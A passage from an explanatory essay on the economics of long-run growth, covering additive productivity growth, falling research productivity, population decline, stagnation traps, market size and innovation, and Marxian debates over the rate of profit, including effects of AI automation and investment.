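All of these estimates use steady percentage growth as the standard. *Should-Read*, Equitable Growth's comment on an early version of the Bloom paper, questions that choice. If 100 researchers once raised a crop's yield from 1 tonne to 2 and another 100 later raised it from 2 to 3, the second group's gain was the same in tonnes but half as large in percentage terms.

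How slow productivity growth looks also depends on the standard used to judge it. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in American business outside farming grew by about 2.8% a year from 1947 to 1973 and by about 1.5% a year from 1973 to the mid-1990s. Growth rose to around 3% a year for a decade as firms adopted computers and the internet, then fell back to about 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. From 2019 to 2024 it was a little under 2% a year, faster than in the previous period but well below the post-war rate.

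*Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) argues that total factor productivity, which leaves out the contribution of capital, has kept rising by about the same amount each year, so its percentage growth rate has fallen as its level has risen. If the American level in 1947 is set to 1, the annual increase is about 0.0245. That was 2.45% growth at first, but only about 1.2% after 40 years, when productivity had doubled, and it would be about 0.8% by 2026. Average growth would be 1.9% a year from 1947 to 1973 and 1.1% from 1973 to 2019, which would account for much of the apparent slowdown.

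Philippon tests this by using data from 1947 to 1983 to forecast the years to 2019, extending either the average percentage growth rate or the average yearly increment. The two methods fit the years up to 1983 about equally well, but the second, additive method forecasts the later years much better. Philippon then repeats the exercise with trends that change over time, using data for 23 countries from 1890 to 2019. The additive forecast is better in every country, and the ten-year errors of the percentage forecast are 30% to 60% larger. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) find strong evidence for the additive model in American data, even when their statistical method starts by assuming that model is unlikely. Professional forecasts also fit the additive model better.

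According to a critique linked in the forum thread *Discussion on Thomas Philippon’s paper on TFP growth being linear*, percentage growth fits longer periods better in a fair comparison, and the additive model does well on recent data mainly because of how it treats random errors. The point about errors has some merit. In the additive model, shocks stay the same absolute size, while in the percentage model they grow with the economy. Philippon reports that yearly changes in American productivity were about as large in absolute terms before the Second World War as after it, which favours the additive model whatever the shape of the underlying trend. The treatment of errors is a weaker explanation for the forecast results, because there the percentage model got the level of productivity wrong as well as the size of the shocks.

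The additive rule also holds only within long periods. Philippon finds that the yearly increment grew in Britain sometime between 1650 and 1700 and again around 1830, and in America around 1930, after electricity had spread. So growth may be additive for a century and still look exponential, or even faster than exponential, over several centuries. This pattern resembles the growth phases of Hanson and Garfinkel more than Kremer's smooth acceleration. Philippon's American series, which runs to 2019, shows no increase in the increment after 1930, so it does not support the view that computers started a new phase.

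Additive productivity growth means that B is −1 for technology in the growth rule from the first section. Incomes grow faster than technology because better technology makes it worthwhile to invest in more equipment. In Philippon's model, output per hour rises by a larger amount each year, although its percentage growth still falls towards zero. A country on that path would keep getting noticeably richer, but its growth would not be self-amplifying.

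Research productivity has fallen sharply even if growth is additive. In Jones's equation with β = 1, constant research effort would produce equal increments each year. But research effort has risen about 23-fold since the 1930s, while the yearly increment, according to Philippon, has stayed the same. Measuring growth in fixed amounts instead of percentages therefore reduces the fall in research productivity from a factor of 41 to roughly 23.

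### From patents to growth

Bloom and Philippon both infer technology from productivity instead of observing ideas directly. If ideas took longer to spread, or regulation stopped firms from using them, the productivity figures would look the same as if ideas had become harder to find. Fort and colleagues try to separate these possibilities by counting patents. Using confidential Census Bureau records, they link American patents to nearly all private firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. They examine whether research spending still produces patents and whether patents are still associated with growth.

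In these records, research spending tripled after 1977 while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat, the pattern Bloom and colleagues describe. But patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose. Two measures meant to account for quality also rose: citations by other firms, and "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. Earlier studies found that patents per dollar fell. Fort and colleagues find the same among publicly listed firms, but those firms account for a shrinking share of patents. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents, for example, fell from 73% to 12%.

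A firm's patenting also rises more with its research spending than it used to. In the late 1970s, a firm that spent 10% more on research tended to get about 2.6% more patents. By the 2010s, it tended to get about 4.8% more. Returns still diminish, since doubling a firm's research budget would give it only about 40% more patents.

The link between patents and growth did not weaken either. In firms whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster over five years, sales per worker also grew faster, by 1.2 points in the first period and 3.7 in the last. The decline was in the part of growth that firms' own patents do not explain. Between 2007 and 2017, the total sales of patenting firms had no net growth, because other factors offset the gain of about 4 percentage points that their new patents predicted.

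The paper cannot identify those factors. It mainly suggests that ideas now spread less between firms, perhaps because large firms have become better at keeping rivals from using them. The share of breakthroughs from firms with more than 10,000 workers fell and then recovered, which would fit this explanation but not prove it.

This evidence weakens the case for a β as high as 3.1, but it does not show that β is zero. In Jones's equation, the number of new ideas per unit of research rises as technology advances if β is below 1, and falls if β is above 1. The rise in patents per dollar therefore suggests that β is below 1, if a patent represents as much new knowledge now as it did in 1977. At β = 0.5, steady growth would still require research effort to grow half as fast as technology.

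Many ideas are never patented, and Fort and colleagues acknowledge that these could matter more for growth and be getting scarcer. The link between a firm's patents and its growth is also only a correlation. A firm can raise its sales per worker by winning customers from a competitor or charging more, and neither improves the economy's technology. Bloom's measure has the opposite weakness, because it treats everything that slows productivity as a problem with research.

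The growth loop depends on the combined effect of the two steps, and Bloom and Fort agree that much more research has coincided with no increase in growth. They differ on whether anyone could change this. If discoveries are running into diminishing returns, more researchers can offset them, but no policy can remove them. If firms are failing to learn from one another, changes to patent law or competition policy might raise growth without more research. Technology could also be advancing quickly at some firms while the economy as a whole stagnates.

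### What a shrinking population would do

Semi-endogenous growth theory has a harsher consequence if population falls. Most growth models assume a constant or growing population, but Charles Jones's *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022) examines what happens if birth rates stay below the level needed to replace each generation, as they already are in most rich countries and in China.

Suppose research effort falls by a constant percentage n each year, in line with population, and technology now grows at a rate g. Each year there are fewer researchers, and with β above zero each of them achieves less. Adding up all future improvements gives a finite total:

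final level of A / present level of A = (1 + β × g / n)^(1/β)

If technology initially improves by 1% a year, the population shrinks by 1% a year, and β, which measures how quickly discoveries get harder, is 3.1, technology never gets more than 58% better than it is now. About 42 percentage points of that gain come in the first century, when the population falls to 37% of its starting size. If the population shrinks by only 0.5% a year, the maximum gain is 89%. Even in Romer's model, where discoveries never get harder, technology levels off at 2.7 times its present level if both rates are 1%, because a population shrinking toward zero produces a limited number of ideas. Jones calls this combination of stagnant living standards and a dwindling population the "Empty Planet".

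This would stop progress rather than delay it, and it would not require a disaster or loss of knowledge. It could also be hard to escape. Parents decide how many children to have without counting how those children's ideas would benefit everyone else. A society that took that benefit into account would have more children, and both its population and income could grow. But Jones shows that if it waits too long to change course, even its best policy may lead to the Empty Planet.

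Several critics accept Jones's arithmetic but question whether research effort has to follow population. In 2024 the United Nations expected world population to keep growing until the 2080s, and the number of researchers could grow even longer. Jones notes that many people in China and India, and many women everywhere, have a talent for research that has gone unused. Bringing them into research would raise research effort for decades, but it is a one-off gain.

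Holger Strulik's *Long-run economic growth despite population decline* (2024) gives education a larger role. If skills rise from one generation to the next faster than the population shrinks, effective research effort keeps growing and technology keeps improving. This result holds in the model, but it requires skills to improve without limit. More years of schooling cannot provide that, because lifespans are limited. Later generations would have to keep learning more in the same number of years, while the knowledge they need to master grows.

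Countries whose populations are already shrinking provide only weak evidence on whether a shrinking world population would slow economic growth. In a study Goff describes, Lianos, Pseiridis and Tsounis found that population growth had no causal effect on economic growth in 19 countries whose populations were flat or falling between 2000 and 2020. They inferred that a shrinking world population might not hold growth back. But a shrinking country can still use ideas from abroad, as Belgium does, while the world as a whole has no outside source of ideas. The study also allowed only five years for an effect to appear, and Goff points out that a child born at the start of that period would still be too young to work or invent anything by the end of it.

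## How weak demand and low profits can hold back research

A firm may have good ideas within reach and researchers ready to hire, and still leave the research undone because it doesn't expect to earn back the cost. The economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt built a theory of growth around this decision in 1992. In their theory, an innovator brings out a better product, takes the market from the previous leader and earns a monopoly profit until a later innovator does the same. *The Schumpeterian Growth Paradigm* (Aghion, Akcigit and Howitt, 2015) gives the value of an innovation as:

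value = yearly profit / (interest rate + yearly chance of displacement)

An innovation's value is its yearly profit divided by the sum of the interest rate, which investors could have earned elsewhere, and the chance that a rival ends the profit in any given year. With a profit of 100, an interest rate of 5% and a displacement risk of 15%, the innovation is worth 100 / 0.20, or 500. If weak demand cuts the profit by 20%, the value falls to 400, and the interest rate would have to fall to 1% to bring it back to 500.

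| Fall in profit | Value at 5% interest | Interest rate that restores a value of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 5% |
| 10% | 450 | 3% |
| 20% | 400 | 1% |
| 25% | 375 | 0% |
| 30% | 350 | −1% |
| 40% | 300 | −3% |

If the interest rate stays at 5%, the amount of research has to adjust instead. Suppose an innovation costs 500 on average, so firms enter research until its value is also 500. With a profit of 80, that happens when the displacement risk is 11%. This risk comes from rivals' innovations, so innovations now arrive at a rate of 11% a year instead of 15%, a drop of about 27%. Innovation therefore falls by a larger percentage than profit. It would fall further still if the remaining firms did not expect to keep their lead for longer.

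### Why interest rates may not fall far enough

Central banks usually respond to weak demand by cutting interest rates, which encourages spending and makes future profits worth more today. The theory of secular stagnation concerns the case where they cannot cut rates far enough.

The neutral rate is the interest rate at which the amount people want to save at full employment equals the amount firms want to invest. Suppose people save a fifth of their income, and income at full employment is 100, so they want to save 20. If firms want to invest only 19 even at the lowest possible interest rate, 1 unit of output goes unsold. Firms cut production, and income falls until it reaches 95 and saving is 19. Saving and investment are equal again, but some workers and factories are idle.

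The lowest possible interest rate is close to zero because people can hold cash, which pays nothing but keeps its face value. Inflation gives central banks some extra room, because the rate after inflation is what matters for saving and investment. With expected inflation of 2%, an interest rate of zero is −2% after inflation. *Aging Output per Capita and Secular Stagnation*, by Eggertsson, Lancastre and Summers, points out that the lower bound therefore causes trouble when the neutral rate is negative and the central bank also aims for low inflation. If full employment needs a rate of −3% after inflation and inflation is 2%, the central bank can only reach −2%, which is a percentage point too high.

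*Secular Stagnation and Monetary Policy* (Summers, 2016) lists reasons why the neutral rate may have fallen. Saving rose because a larger share of total income went to the rich, who save more of their income, because people expected to live longer, and because developing countries built up financial reserves. Investment fell partly because the industrial world's labour force had stopped growing, which was Hansen's reason.

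Technology also reduced the demand for investment. A good law firm once needed 1,300 square feet of office space per lawyer, but by 2016 some firms were aiming for less than 600 because their lawyers needed fewer filing cabinets and assistants. Computers and other equipment had also become cheaper, so the same amount of saving bought more of them.

In early 2016, markets expected interest rates after inflation to average −0.25% in the United States, −0.07% in Japan and −0.83% in the euro area over the next ten years. Most estimates Summers cites put the American neutral rate well below zero. These figures fit his account, but they don't show that weak demand was holding back research.

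By 2026, central bankers in several countries shared the American worry that AI investment was pushing up interest rates, according to 凤凰网's *全球疯狂押注AI，一个意想不到的代价出现了* (2026), a Chinese report on the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. The Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank raised rates in September. Some officials thought the neutral rate had risen, though they couldn't tell by how much. The lower bound on interest rates therefore does not limit research today, but it is a danger in a future slump.

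### How a stagnation trap works

In Summers's account, slower technical progress can contribute to weak demand. In *Stagnation Traps*, Benigno and Fornaro (2015) add that weak demand also slows technical progress. Their model combines Aghion and Howitt's theory of innovation with unemployment and a lower bound on interest rates.

The first part of the model is a relation between employment and growth. When more people have jobs, firms produce and sell more, so a new product earns more and entrepreneurs spend more on research. With the values that Benigno and Fornaro use for households' preferences, this gives:

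g² = k × L

Here g is next year's productivity divided by this year's, so 1.02 means growth of 2%. L is the share of the labour force in work, and k is a constant that reflects the cost of research and the profit from success.

The second relation comes from households' spending. People who expect their incomes to grow quickly want to spend some of the gain now, and it takes a high interest rate to persuade them to wait. People who expect slow growth want to save, and it takes a low interest rate to persuade them to spend. Demand holds steady only if:

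g = q × (1 + i) / w

The interest rate is i, w is this year's wages divided by last year's, and q is the weight households give to next year compared with this year. The central bank cuts i when employment falls, but cannot cut it below zero.

One of their illustrations uses q = 0.99 and wages that fall by 2% a year, so w = 0.98. If growth is 2% at full employment, the two relations hold together in two different situations:

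| | Full employment | Stagnation trap |
|---|---|---|
| Share of labour force in work | 100% | 98.1% |
| Interest rate | 1.0% | 0% |
| Productivity growth | 2.0% | 1.0% |

Workers, technology and the cost of research are the same in both columns, but people's expectations differ. Suppose everyone comes to believe that growth will be 1%. Households foresee lower incomes and cut their spending. The central bank lowers the interest rate to zero, but that isn't enough to restore demand, so firms lay off workers. With lower sales, entrepreneurs expect less profit from new products and do less research. Growth then turns out to be 1%, as people expected, so they have no reason to change their expectations.

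The trap requires both a lower bound on interest rates and research that depends on profit. If the central bank could cut rates below zero, it would do so until demand recovered. If growth stayed at 2% whatever firms earned, households' future incomes would be safe and they would keep spending. Pessimism also has no lasting effect unless the interest rate at full employment is already low. Ageing and inequality can lower that rate by increasing saving, which exposes an economy to the trap without directly causing it.

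Wages fall during a trap only in the simplest version of Benigno and Fornaro's model. When households in the model also save in case they lose their jobs, wages and prices can keep rising. The result depends more on the assumption that households are fairly unwilling to postpone spending when interest rates rise, which most estimates support.

Benigno and Fornaro then calculate how much a trap might slow growth. They set growth at full employment to 2% and assume that output in the trap is 7.5% below what the economy could produce, midway between the estimates of 5% and 10% for Japan's long slump. The last column below shows how long productivity would take to double at each growth rate.

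| Who innovates | Productivity growth | Interest rate after inflation | Years to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full employment, any version | 2.00% | 1.50% | 35 |
| Trap, newcomers innovate | 1.67% | 0.85% | 42 |
| Trap, established firms innovate | 1.37% | 0.26% | 51 |
| Trap, established firms innovate and others benefit | 1.21% | −0.06% | 58 |

In the model, a slump reduces growth least when newcomers do the research, because a successful newcomer then faces fewer challengers and keeps its lead longer. Established firms don't get this benefit, so they cut research more. In the last version, each firm's profit also depends on other firms' progress, which makes everyone's cuts more damaging.

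Benigno and Fornaro present these figures to check that the effect's size is plausible. American output per hour grew by 2.61% a year in 1998–2007 and 1.24% a year in 2008–2014. Even the largest fall in the table is little more than half of that slowdown, so a trap would leave much of it unexplained.

### Getting out

A trap can end by itself if people become more optimistic. Growth then returns to 2%, but it doesn't exceed 2% for long enough to make up for the lost growth, so output is permanently lower than it would have been without the trap.

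A government could end the trap sooner by paying for research whenever growth falls. In the example, an interest rate of zero is consistent with growth of only 1%. If a subsidy guarantees enough research for growth of 1.5%, whatever profits firms expect, nobody has reason to expect 1%. Households spend more, employment recovers, and full employment is the only possible outcome. The subsidy can fall to zero as growth returns to 2%, so the government may never have to pay it if people believe from the start that it would.

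A subsidy too small to guarantee growth above 1% could make things worse. The trap would remain, and growth in it would still be 1%. But because the government would cover part of the cost, research would produce that growth with lower profits, and so with fewer people in work.

In theory, a central bank could also rule out the trap by committing to return interest rates to normal after a short time at zero. People could then no longer expect the many years of zero rates that the trap depends on. But raising rates during a slump deepens it, so the central bank would be tempted to break its promise, and people would know this. A promise to subsidize research is more believable because a government has no such reason to break it in a slump.

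### Whether invention follows sales

This argument depends on firms doing less research when they expect to sell less. That is hard to test, because a successful invention also creates its own market. In *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), Acemoglu and Linn avoided this problem by using the ageing of the American baby boomers. As the boomers grew older, the market for drugs taken mostly by young people shrank and the market for drugs taken by middle-aged people grew, for reasons unrelated to pharmaceutical science.

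Acemoglu and Linn estimated how much people of each age spent on each category of drug. Holding those patterns fixed, they calculated how changes in the population and its income would have altered the size of each market, and compared the results with the number of new drugs that American regulators approved. A 1% increase in the size of the potential market led to about 4% more new drugs, excluding generics. For drugs with an active ingredient new to the United States, the increase was 4–6%.

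Those effects are more plausible than they look because actual sales seem to rise by about 4% when the potential market grows by 1%. The number of new drugs therefore rises roughly in proportion to actual sales. Dubois, De Mouzon and colleagues, in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, find a much weaker response, with a 1% larger market leading to only about 0.25% more new drugs. If sales fell by 20%, the first estimate implies about 20% fewer new drugs and the second about 5% fewer. Both estimates suggest that lower sales lead to fewer new drugs, but they differ enough to determine whether a trap would be a serious problem or a minor one.

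Basic science may respond even less to demand. In *Market Size and Research Evidence from the Pharmaceutical Industry*, Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins studied Medicare Part D, the public insurance scheme that increased drug sales to older Americans. They found that market size had no effect on biomedical research in the decade after the scheme began. Weak demand could slow product development while leaving the discoveries behind those products largely unaffected, at least for a time.

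A drug usually takes 10–15 years to get from research to approval, and Acemoglu and Linn infer that firms respond to the sales they expect 10–20 years ahead. A stagnation trap involves pessimism about the next two decades, so it could lower those expectations a great deal, whereas an ordinary recession should barely affect them.

Drug studies also compare one market with another, and companies can move researchers between markets. If a firm drops a drug for young people and develops one for the middle-aged instead, research shifts toward the market with better expected sales, but the total amount of research stays the same. When demand falls everywhere, firms have no growing market to move researchers to. The drug studies therefore show that expected sales steer research, but they are much weaker evidence of how far total research would fall in a general slump.

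### Objections to the interest-rate account

In *Demand-Side Secular Stagnation of Productivity Growth*, the economist Servaas Storm agrees that weak demand slows technology but rejects Summers's explanation. Banks create new money when they lend, so existing savings do not limit lending. Storm also argues that firms invest when they expect customers, and that the interest rate makes little difference. The American economy also showed no obvious shortage of demand after 2010, since its output grew at least as fast as official estimates of what it could produce.

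Summers notes that the gap between actual and potential output had narrowed only because official forecasters kept lowering their estimates of potential output. Storm accepts that potential growth declined but argues that weak demand caused the decline, because firms with few customers put off buying new equipment, which slows productivity growth. In this account, central banks then mistake the slow growth for a natural limit and raise interest rates as soon as the economy recovers. But a shortage of good inventions would also lower potential output, and Storm acknowledges that no single test can prove that demand is responsible.

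If Storm is right that interest rates matter little, the table at the start of this section overstates how much low rates can help research. Weak demand would then be dangerous even in years like 2026, when interest rates are well above zero. *Do Low Interest Rates Harm Innovation, Competition, and Productivity Growth?*, by López-Salido, Goldberg and Chikis, also discusses some models in which very low rates reduce growth by entrenching market leaders that do little research.

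Customers abroad can make up for weak demand at home, though Benigno and Fornaro leave out foreign trade. Acemoglu and Linn put the American share of the world drug market at about 40%. If a company makes 40% of its sales in America, a 20% fall in those sales reduces its total sales by 8%. If profits fall in proportion, the innovation in the first example is still worth 460, and an interest rate of 3.4% would restore its full value. A slump in one country is therefore a much smaller threat to research than a slump across the industrial world. Summers thought that the same forces were at work in all the rich economies, in which case exports would help less.

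Firms also innovate to cut their costs, which might seem more urgent when sales are poor. The effect of energy prices offers some support for this. Newell, Jaffe and Stavins, cited by Acemoglu and Linn, found that air conditioners sold at Sears became cheaper but hardly more efficient between 1960 and 1980. Over the next decade, the air conditioners became much more efficient while their cost barely changed, and the researchers attribute this to higher energy prices.

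A slump usually makes labour cheaper. Storm argues that when wages grow slowly, firms have less reason to buy machines that save labour, and productivity suffers. The saving also depends on output, so a machine that saves an hour of work on each product is worth more to a factory that makes a million of them than to one that makes half a million. Cost-cutting can keep some research going in a slump, but it is unlikely to offset the loss of sales unless the cost that firms want to cut is rising.

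Whether low profits discourage innovation depends on why they are low. Aghion and colleagues describe rivals with equally good technology, each of which would gain by moving ahead. If such a firm earns 50 without an innovation and 100 with it, the gain is 50. Fiercer competition might cut these profits to 20 and 90, which raises the gain to 70. Weak demand that cuts both profits by 20% lowers the gain to 40. In data from 17 British industries between 1973 and 1994, innovation rose with competition up to a point, but fell when already intense competition increased further.

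### Slower growth, with exceptions

Technology keeps improving in all three versions of the trap in the table, but more slowly. The trap delays technology by lowering the growth rate, but it does not make the economy shrink. Growth in the model cannot fall below zero because the model includes no way for technology to be lost.

Semi-endogenous growth theory implies a smaller loss. For growth to fall from 2.00% to 1.21% in the trap, research has to fall by about 40% relative to existing technology. With β at 3.1, the high estimate of how fast research gets harder, a permanent cut of that size would eventually leave technology about 15% below its previous path, but growth would return to the rate that population growth allows. Households would then have reason to spend again, so the trap would be hard to sustain permanently, though the recovery could take decades.

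The model can't show how a trap would affect self-amplifying growth, because its growth rate is constant both in the trap and at full employment. But its demand relation suggests that an economy would be hard to trap once people expected growth to accelerate. If they expected growth of 5% or 10% a year, they would want to spend now, and interest rates would stay well above zero. The risk is greater before then, while most people still expect slow growth and a technology that could speed it up needs funding.

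Benigno and Fornaro's model treats all industries alike, so no single technology can escape the slump. Acemoglu and Linn's model of drug research allows for an escape. The rate of innovation for each drug depends on that drug's sales, the difficulty of the science and the interest rate, but not on sales of anything else. If a slump lowered the interest rate from 5% to 1% and left one product's sales unchanged, the value of the innovation in the first example would rise from 500 to 625. A technology with loyal buyers or patient investors could therefore advance faster during a general slump, if it didn't depend on progress in the industries around it.

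Investment in AI can grow even when other business investment is weak. Econbrowser's *Interest Sensitive and Insensitive Investment and the Two Speed Economy* (2026) reports that American investment in computing equipment and software kept growing through the third quarter of 2026 despite high interest rates. Other business investment, excluding data centres and power supply, was below its recent peak. AI spending is also large enough to support demand elsewhere. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, credits it with keeping world growth at about 3% (Shalal and Wee, *AI investment keeps global growth around 3%, with major Asia benefits*, 2026).

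Higher interest rates reduce the value of other research. If competition for capital raised the rate from 5% to 7%, the innovation worth 500 would be worth about 455, even if sales didn't fall. AI developers have so far avoided most of this pressure, but Menzie Chinn, who wrote the Econbrowser post, expects them to become more sensitive to interest rates as they borrow more to build data centres.

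## The argument that profitability falls in the long run

Weak demand is one reason for firms to expect too little profit from research. Karl Marx gave another, which would apply even if firms could sell everything they made. He argued that each firm raises its own profit by replacing workers with machines, but that when all firms do this, the average return on capital falls. If it falls far enough, investors stop paying for new technology.

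Marx's rate of profit is:

rate of profit = s / (c + v)

Here c is the capital invested in machinery and materials, v is the capital spent on wages, and s is the surplus, the value that workers add beyond their own wages. If all three are 50, the rate of profit is 50 / (50 + 50), or 50%. If c triples to 150 and nothing else changes, the rate falls to 50 / (150 + 50), or 25%.

In Marx's theory, the surplus doesn't grow with the machinery because only human labour creates new value. A firm that mechanises before its rivals still gains until they catch up, since it can sell at the old price while its costs are lower.

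A larger surplus can reverse the fall. If the surplus doubles to 100, the rate returns to 100 / (150 + 50), or 50%. Defenders of Marx can reply that the surplus, unlike machinery, has a limit. Workers who add a surplus of 100 on top of wages of 50 add 150 in total. If that is the most they can add, machinery worth 1,500 would keep the rate at 10% or less even if wages were zero. But c measures the cost of machines, not their number. If technology makes machines two thirds cheaper, a factory can have three times as many for the same 50, and the rate does not fall.

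Basu (2024), in *Technical Change and the Rate of Profit in Classical-Marxian Models*, connects the rate of profit to investment:

growth rate of capital = k × (r − m)

Let r be the rate of profit, m the lowest rate at which firms will invest, and k the share of profit above that minimum that firms invest. If k is 0.5 and m is 5%, capital grows by 5% a year when r is 15% and by 2.5% when r is 10%. Firms stop investing when r is 5% or lower. That would cut off the growth loop's funds for new equipment and probably much of its money for research.

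### Profit when machines do almost everything

In *Artificial intelligence and future of capitalism*, the economist Branko Milanovic (2026) applies Marx's formula to near-complete automation. AI increases constant capital (c) and leaves very little variable capital (v). Hardly any workers remain to produce surplus value, so the rate of profit approaches zero and capitalists have no reason to invest.

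Milanovic notes that this conflicts with the widespread expectation that AI will raise profits. He resolves the conflict by adding a second sector of work that people do better than machines or that customers prefer people to do, such as nursing, sport and the best cooking. Capital moves wherever it earns most until both sectors earn the same rate of profit. The automated sector then receives part of the surplus that workers create in the second sector. The figures below are invented to show how this works.

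| Sector | Machinery | Wages | Surplus created | Rate on its own | Profit once rates are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated | 900 | 10 | 10 | 1% | 309 |
| Labour-intensive | 90 | 500 | 500 | 85% | 201 |
| Whole economy | 990 | 510 | 510 | 34% | 510 |

If AI took over the labour-intensive sector too, profits would disappear. Milanovic thinks mainstream economics leads to the same result, because people without wages could not buy the output unless governments redistributed income on a huge scale. A commenter on the essay disagreed, citing the economist Michał Kalecki's argument that profits equal investment plus what capitalists consume. On that view, owners can keep profits up by buying from one another, even if no one earns wages.

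Even if Milanovic is right, automation has to come before the collapse in profits. Investors might refuse to pay for the last stages of automation, but by then AI would already be doing most of the work. His argument is therefore a better reason to expect growth to end after advanced AI arrives than to expect advanced AI never to arrive.

### Okishio's theorem

In 1961 the Japanese Marxist economist Nobuo Okishio showed that Marx's conclusion does not follow if real wages stay the same. Nakatani and Hagiwara (1997), in *Product Innovation and the Rate of Profit*, give a simple version of the proof. Suppose a firm adopts a technique because it cuts costs at current prices. Other firms copy it, prices adjust, and capital moves until every industry earns the same rate of profit. If the technique is used to make something that workers or other industries need, this general rate rises. If it is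 used only to make luxuries, the general rate does not change.

An example economy with a single product, used both as equipment and to pay workers, shows why wages matter. In the table, a new technique uses more equipment and much less labour to produce the same 100 units.

| | Old technique | New technique, same hourly wage | New technique, same wage share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment used up | 20 | 50 | 50 |
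| Hours of work | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Pay per hour | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.25 |
| Total wages | 40 | 8 | 25 |
| Profit | 40 | 42 | 25 |
| Rate of profit | 67% | 72% | 33% |

At the old hourly wage, the new technique costs 58 instead of 60, so firms adopt it and the rate of profit rises, although production now uses far more equipment. If workers still receive half of what remains after replacing the equipment, as in the last column, their hourly pay triples and the rate of profit halves. The rate of profit rises if the new hourly wage is below 0.50, as in Okishio's result, and falls if it is above 0.50, as Marx argued.

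If the new technique needed no workers, firms would spend 50 on equipment and make a profit of 50, a rate of 100%. In Okishio's framework, profit exists because production yields more than it uses up, whether people or machines do the work. Milanovic's prediction of zero profit therefore depends either on Marx's theory that only labour creates value or on a shortage of buyers.

Nakatani and Hagiwara discuss several objections to the theorem. It still holds when equipment lasts for many years, but it can fail when one process makes several products, or when firms choose techniques at temporarily unusual prices. Anwar Shaikh, one of the best-known defenders of Marx's argument, argues that competition forces firms to cut prices and adopt techniques that lower everyone's profits. Nakatani and Hagiwara answer that this would require firms to keep misjudging the results indefinitely. They also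 extend the theorem to new products, provided workers end up no worse off.

They conclude that a long-run fall in the rate of profit must come from rising real wages. This is compatible with Marx's argument, because he assumed that wages would roughly keep pace with productivity. *Marx after Okishio* (Basu and Orellana, 2022) gives conditions under which a cost-cutting technique lowers the rate of profit while the ratio of surplus to wages stays constant. Basu's later paper finds that such a fall is most likely where workers have strong bargaining power, as they did in rich countries until the late 1970s. A technology that makes workers easier to replace would weaken that power and so tend to protect profits.

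### Overcapacity since the 1970s

The historian Robert Brenner attributes low profits to competition between manufacturers. After the Second World War, German and Japanese firms returned to export markets that American firms already supplied. Older producers had paid for factories that they could not use for anything else, so they stayed in business even when returns were poor. In Brenner's account, as Benanav describes it in *A Dissipating Glut*, too many producers pushed down prices and profit rates, firms invested less, and growth slowed. Benanav stresses that the theory doesn't require demand to be fixed.

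Seth Ackerman attacked this account in Jacobin's *Robert Brenner’s Unprofitable Theory of Global Stagnation* (2023). *12 Profit Rate*, an online collection of notes on the dispute, quotes the main objections. One is that cheap manufactured goods reduce costs for the firms that buy them, so lower prices should move profits to other industries without reducing the total. Ackerman also asks how an economy can invest too little yet always have too many factories, since years of low investment should remove the excess.

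American figures mostly support the first objection. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Returns for Domestic Nonfinancial Business* (2026) calculates profit as a percentage of the value of buildings, equipment and other produced assets. The table shows the results before tax.

| Industry | 2004 | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All industries except finance | 13.9% | 13.3% | 14.3% |
| Manufacturing | 13.4% | 12.5% | 11.3% |
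| Durable goods, such as cars and machinery | 8.2% | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Retail | 9.9% | 9.6% | 15.3% |
| Information | 13.8% | 12.9% | 10.9% |

Brenner's theory fits durable goods reasonably well, since their makers earned low and falling returns. But retailers, which sell many of those goods, did much better, and the overall rate of return rose slightly.

Ackerman also disputes that growth has stagnated, pointing out that world growth has averaged 2.5% a year since 1973, against 1.4% in the boom before the First World War. Michael Roberts, a Marxist economist who rejects Brenner's explanation but defends Marx's, replied in Spectre's *On Profitability and Reforming Capitalism* (2023) that China accounts for much of the recent growth. In the 2010s, income per person grew by 7.1% a year in China and by 1.5% in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

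In *We're All Stagnationists Now* (Jacobin, 2023), Benanav defends Brenner as a theorist of long waves who does not predict a final crisis. If he is right, overcapacity could delay technology for decades without permanently ending investment in it.

### What profits have done

The Bureau of Economic Analysis puts the pre-tax rate of profit for American corporations outside finance at 13.6% in 1965 and 1966. The rate fell to 6.9% in 1982 and has since ranged from 6.9% in 2001 to 11.4% in 2021. In 2024, the latest year available, it was 10.7% (8.7% after tax), about a fifth below the 1960s peak. The fall after the mid-1960s was large, but in the more than 40 years since 1982 the rate has not fallen below its level that year.

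Both forces in Marx's argument are visible in these figures. In 2004, corporations had about $2.05 of produced assets for each dollar of output, after allowing for wear and tear. By 2024 they had about $2.20, which on its own would have lowered the rate of profit. But the share of output going to profit and interest rose from 18.7% to 23.5%, so the rate of profit rose from 9.1% to 10.7%.

The measured rate of profit also depends on how fast equipment is assumed to lose value. If machines wear out faster than statisticians assume, firms own less capital than the figures show, and the same profit is a higher rate of return. According to Roberts, Ackerman's version of the official figures for American business stays at 18–20% from 1985 onwards. With Canadian assumptions about depreciation, the rate rises from 16% in the late 1980s to 28% or 32% before the pandemic. Roberts objects that Canadian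 equipment may age differently, and reports that the rate falls if depreciation is ignored. The official figures lie between these extremes, and the long-run trend is too sensitive to such choices to prove a law of falling profitability.

Evidence from other countries is more favourable to Marx. Roberts cites estimates that the rate in four European countries was lower in 2019 than in 1960. *12 Profit Rate* describes a study by Tomas Rotta and Rishi Kumar, which found that the world rate fell between 2000 and 2014, mainly because capital grew faster than the surplus.

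More recent figures exist for profits as a share of output. *Corporate profits just hit roughly 13.5% of GDP, twice the historic average* (Tully, 2026) reports that American corporate profits reached 13.37% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, compared with mostly 6–7% between 1945 and 2003. *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High* (Baker, 2026) uses a slightly different measure and finds that after-tax profits rose from 5.8% of GDP in 2000 to 12.2%. A high profit share does not guarantee a high rate of profit, because firms may need more capital to earn those profits, and the rate-of-profit figures do not yet include the heavy spending on data centres since 2024. Still, American companies are not short of profits to invest.

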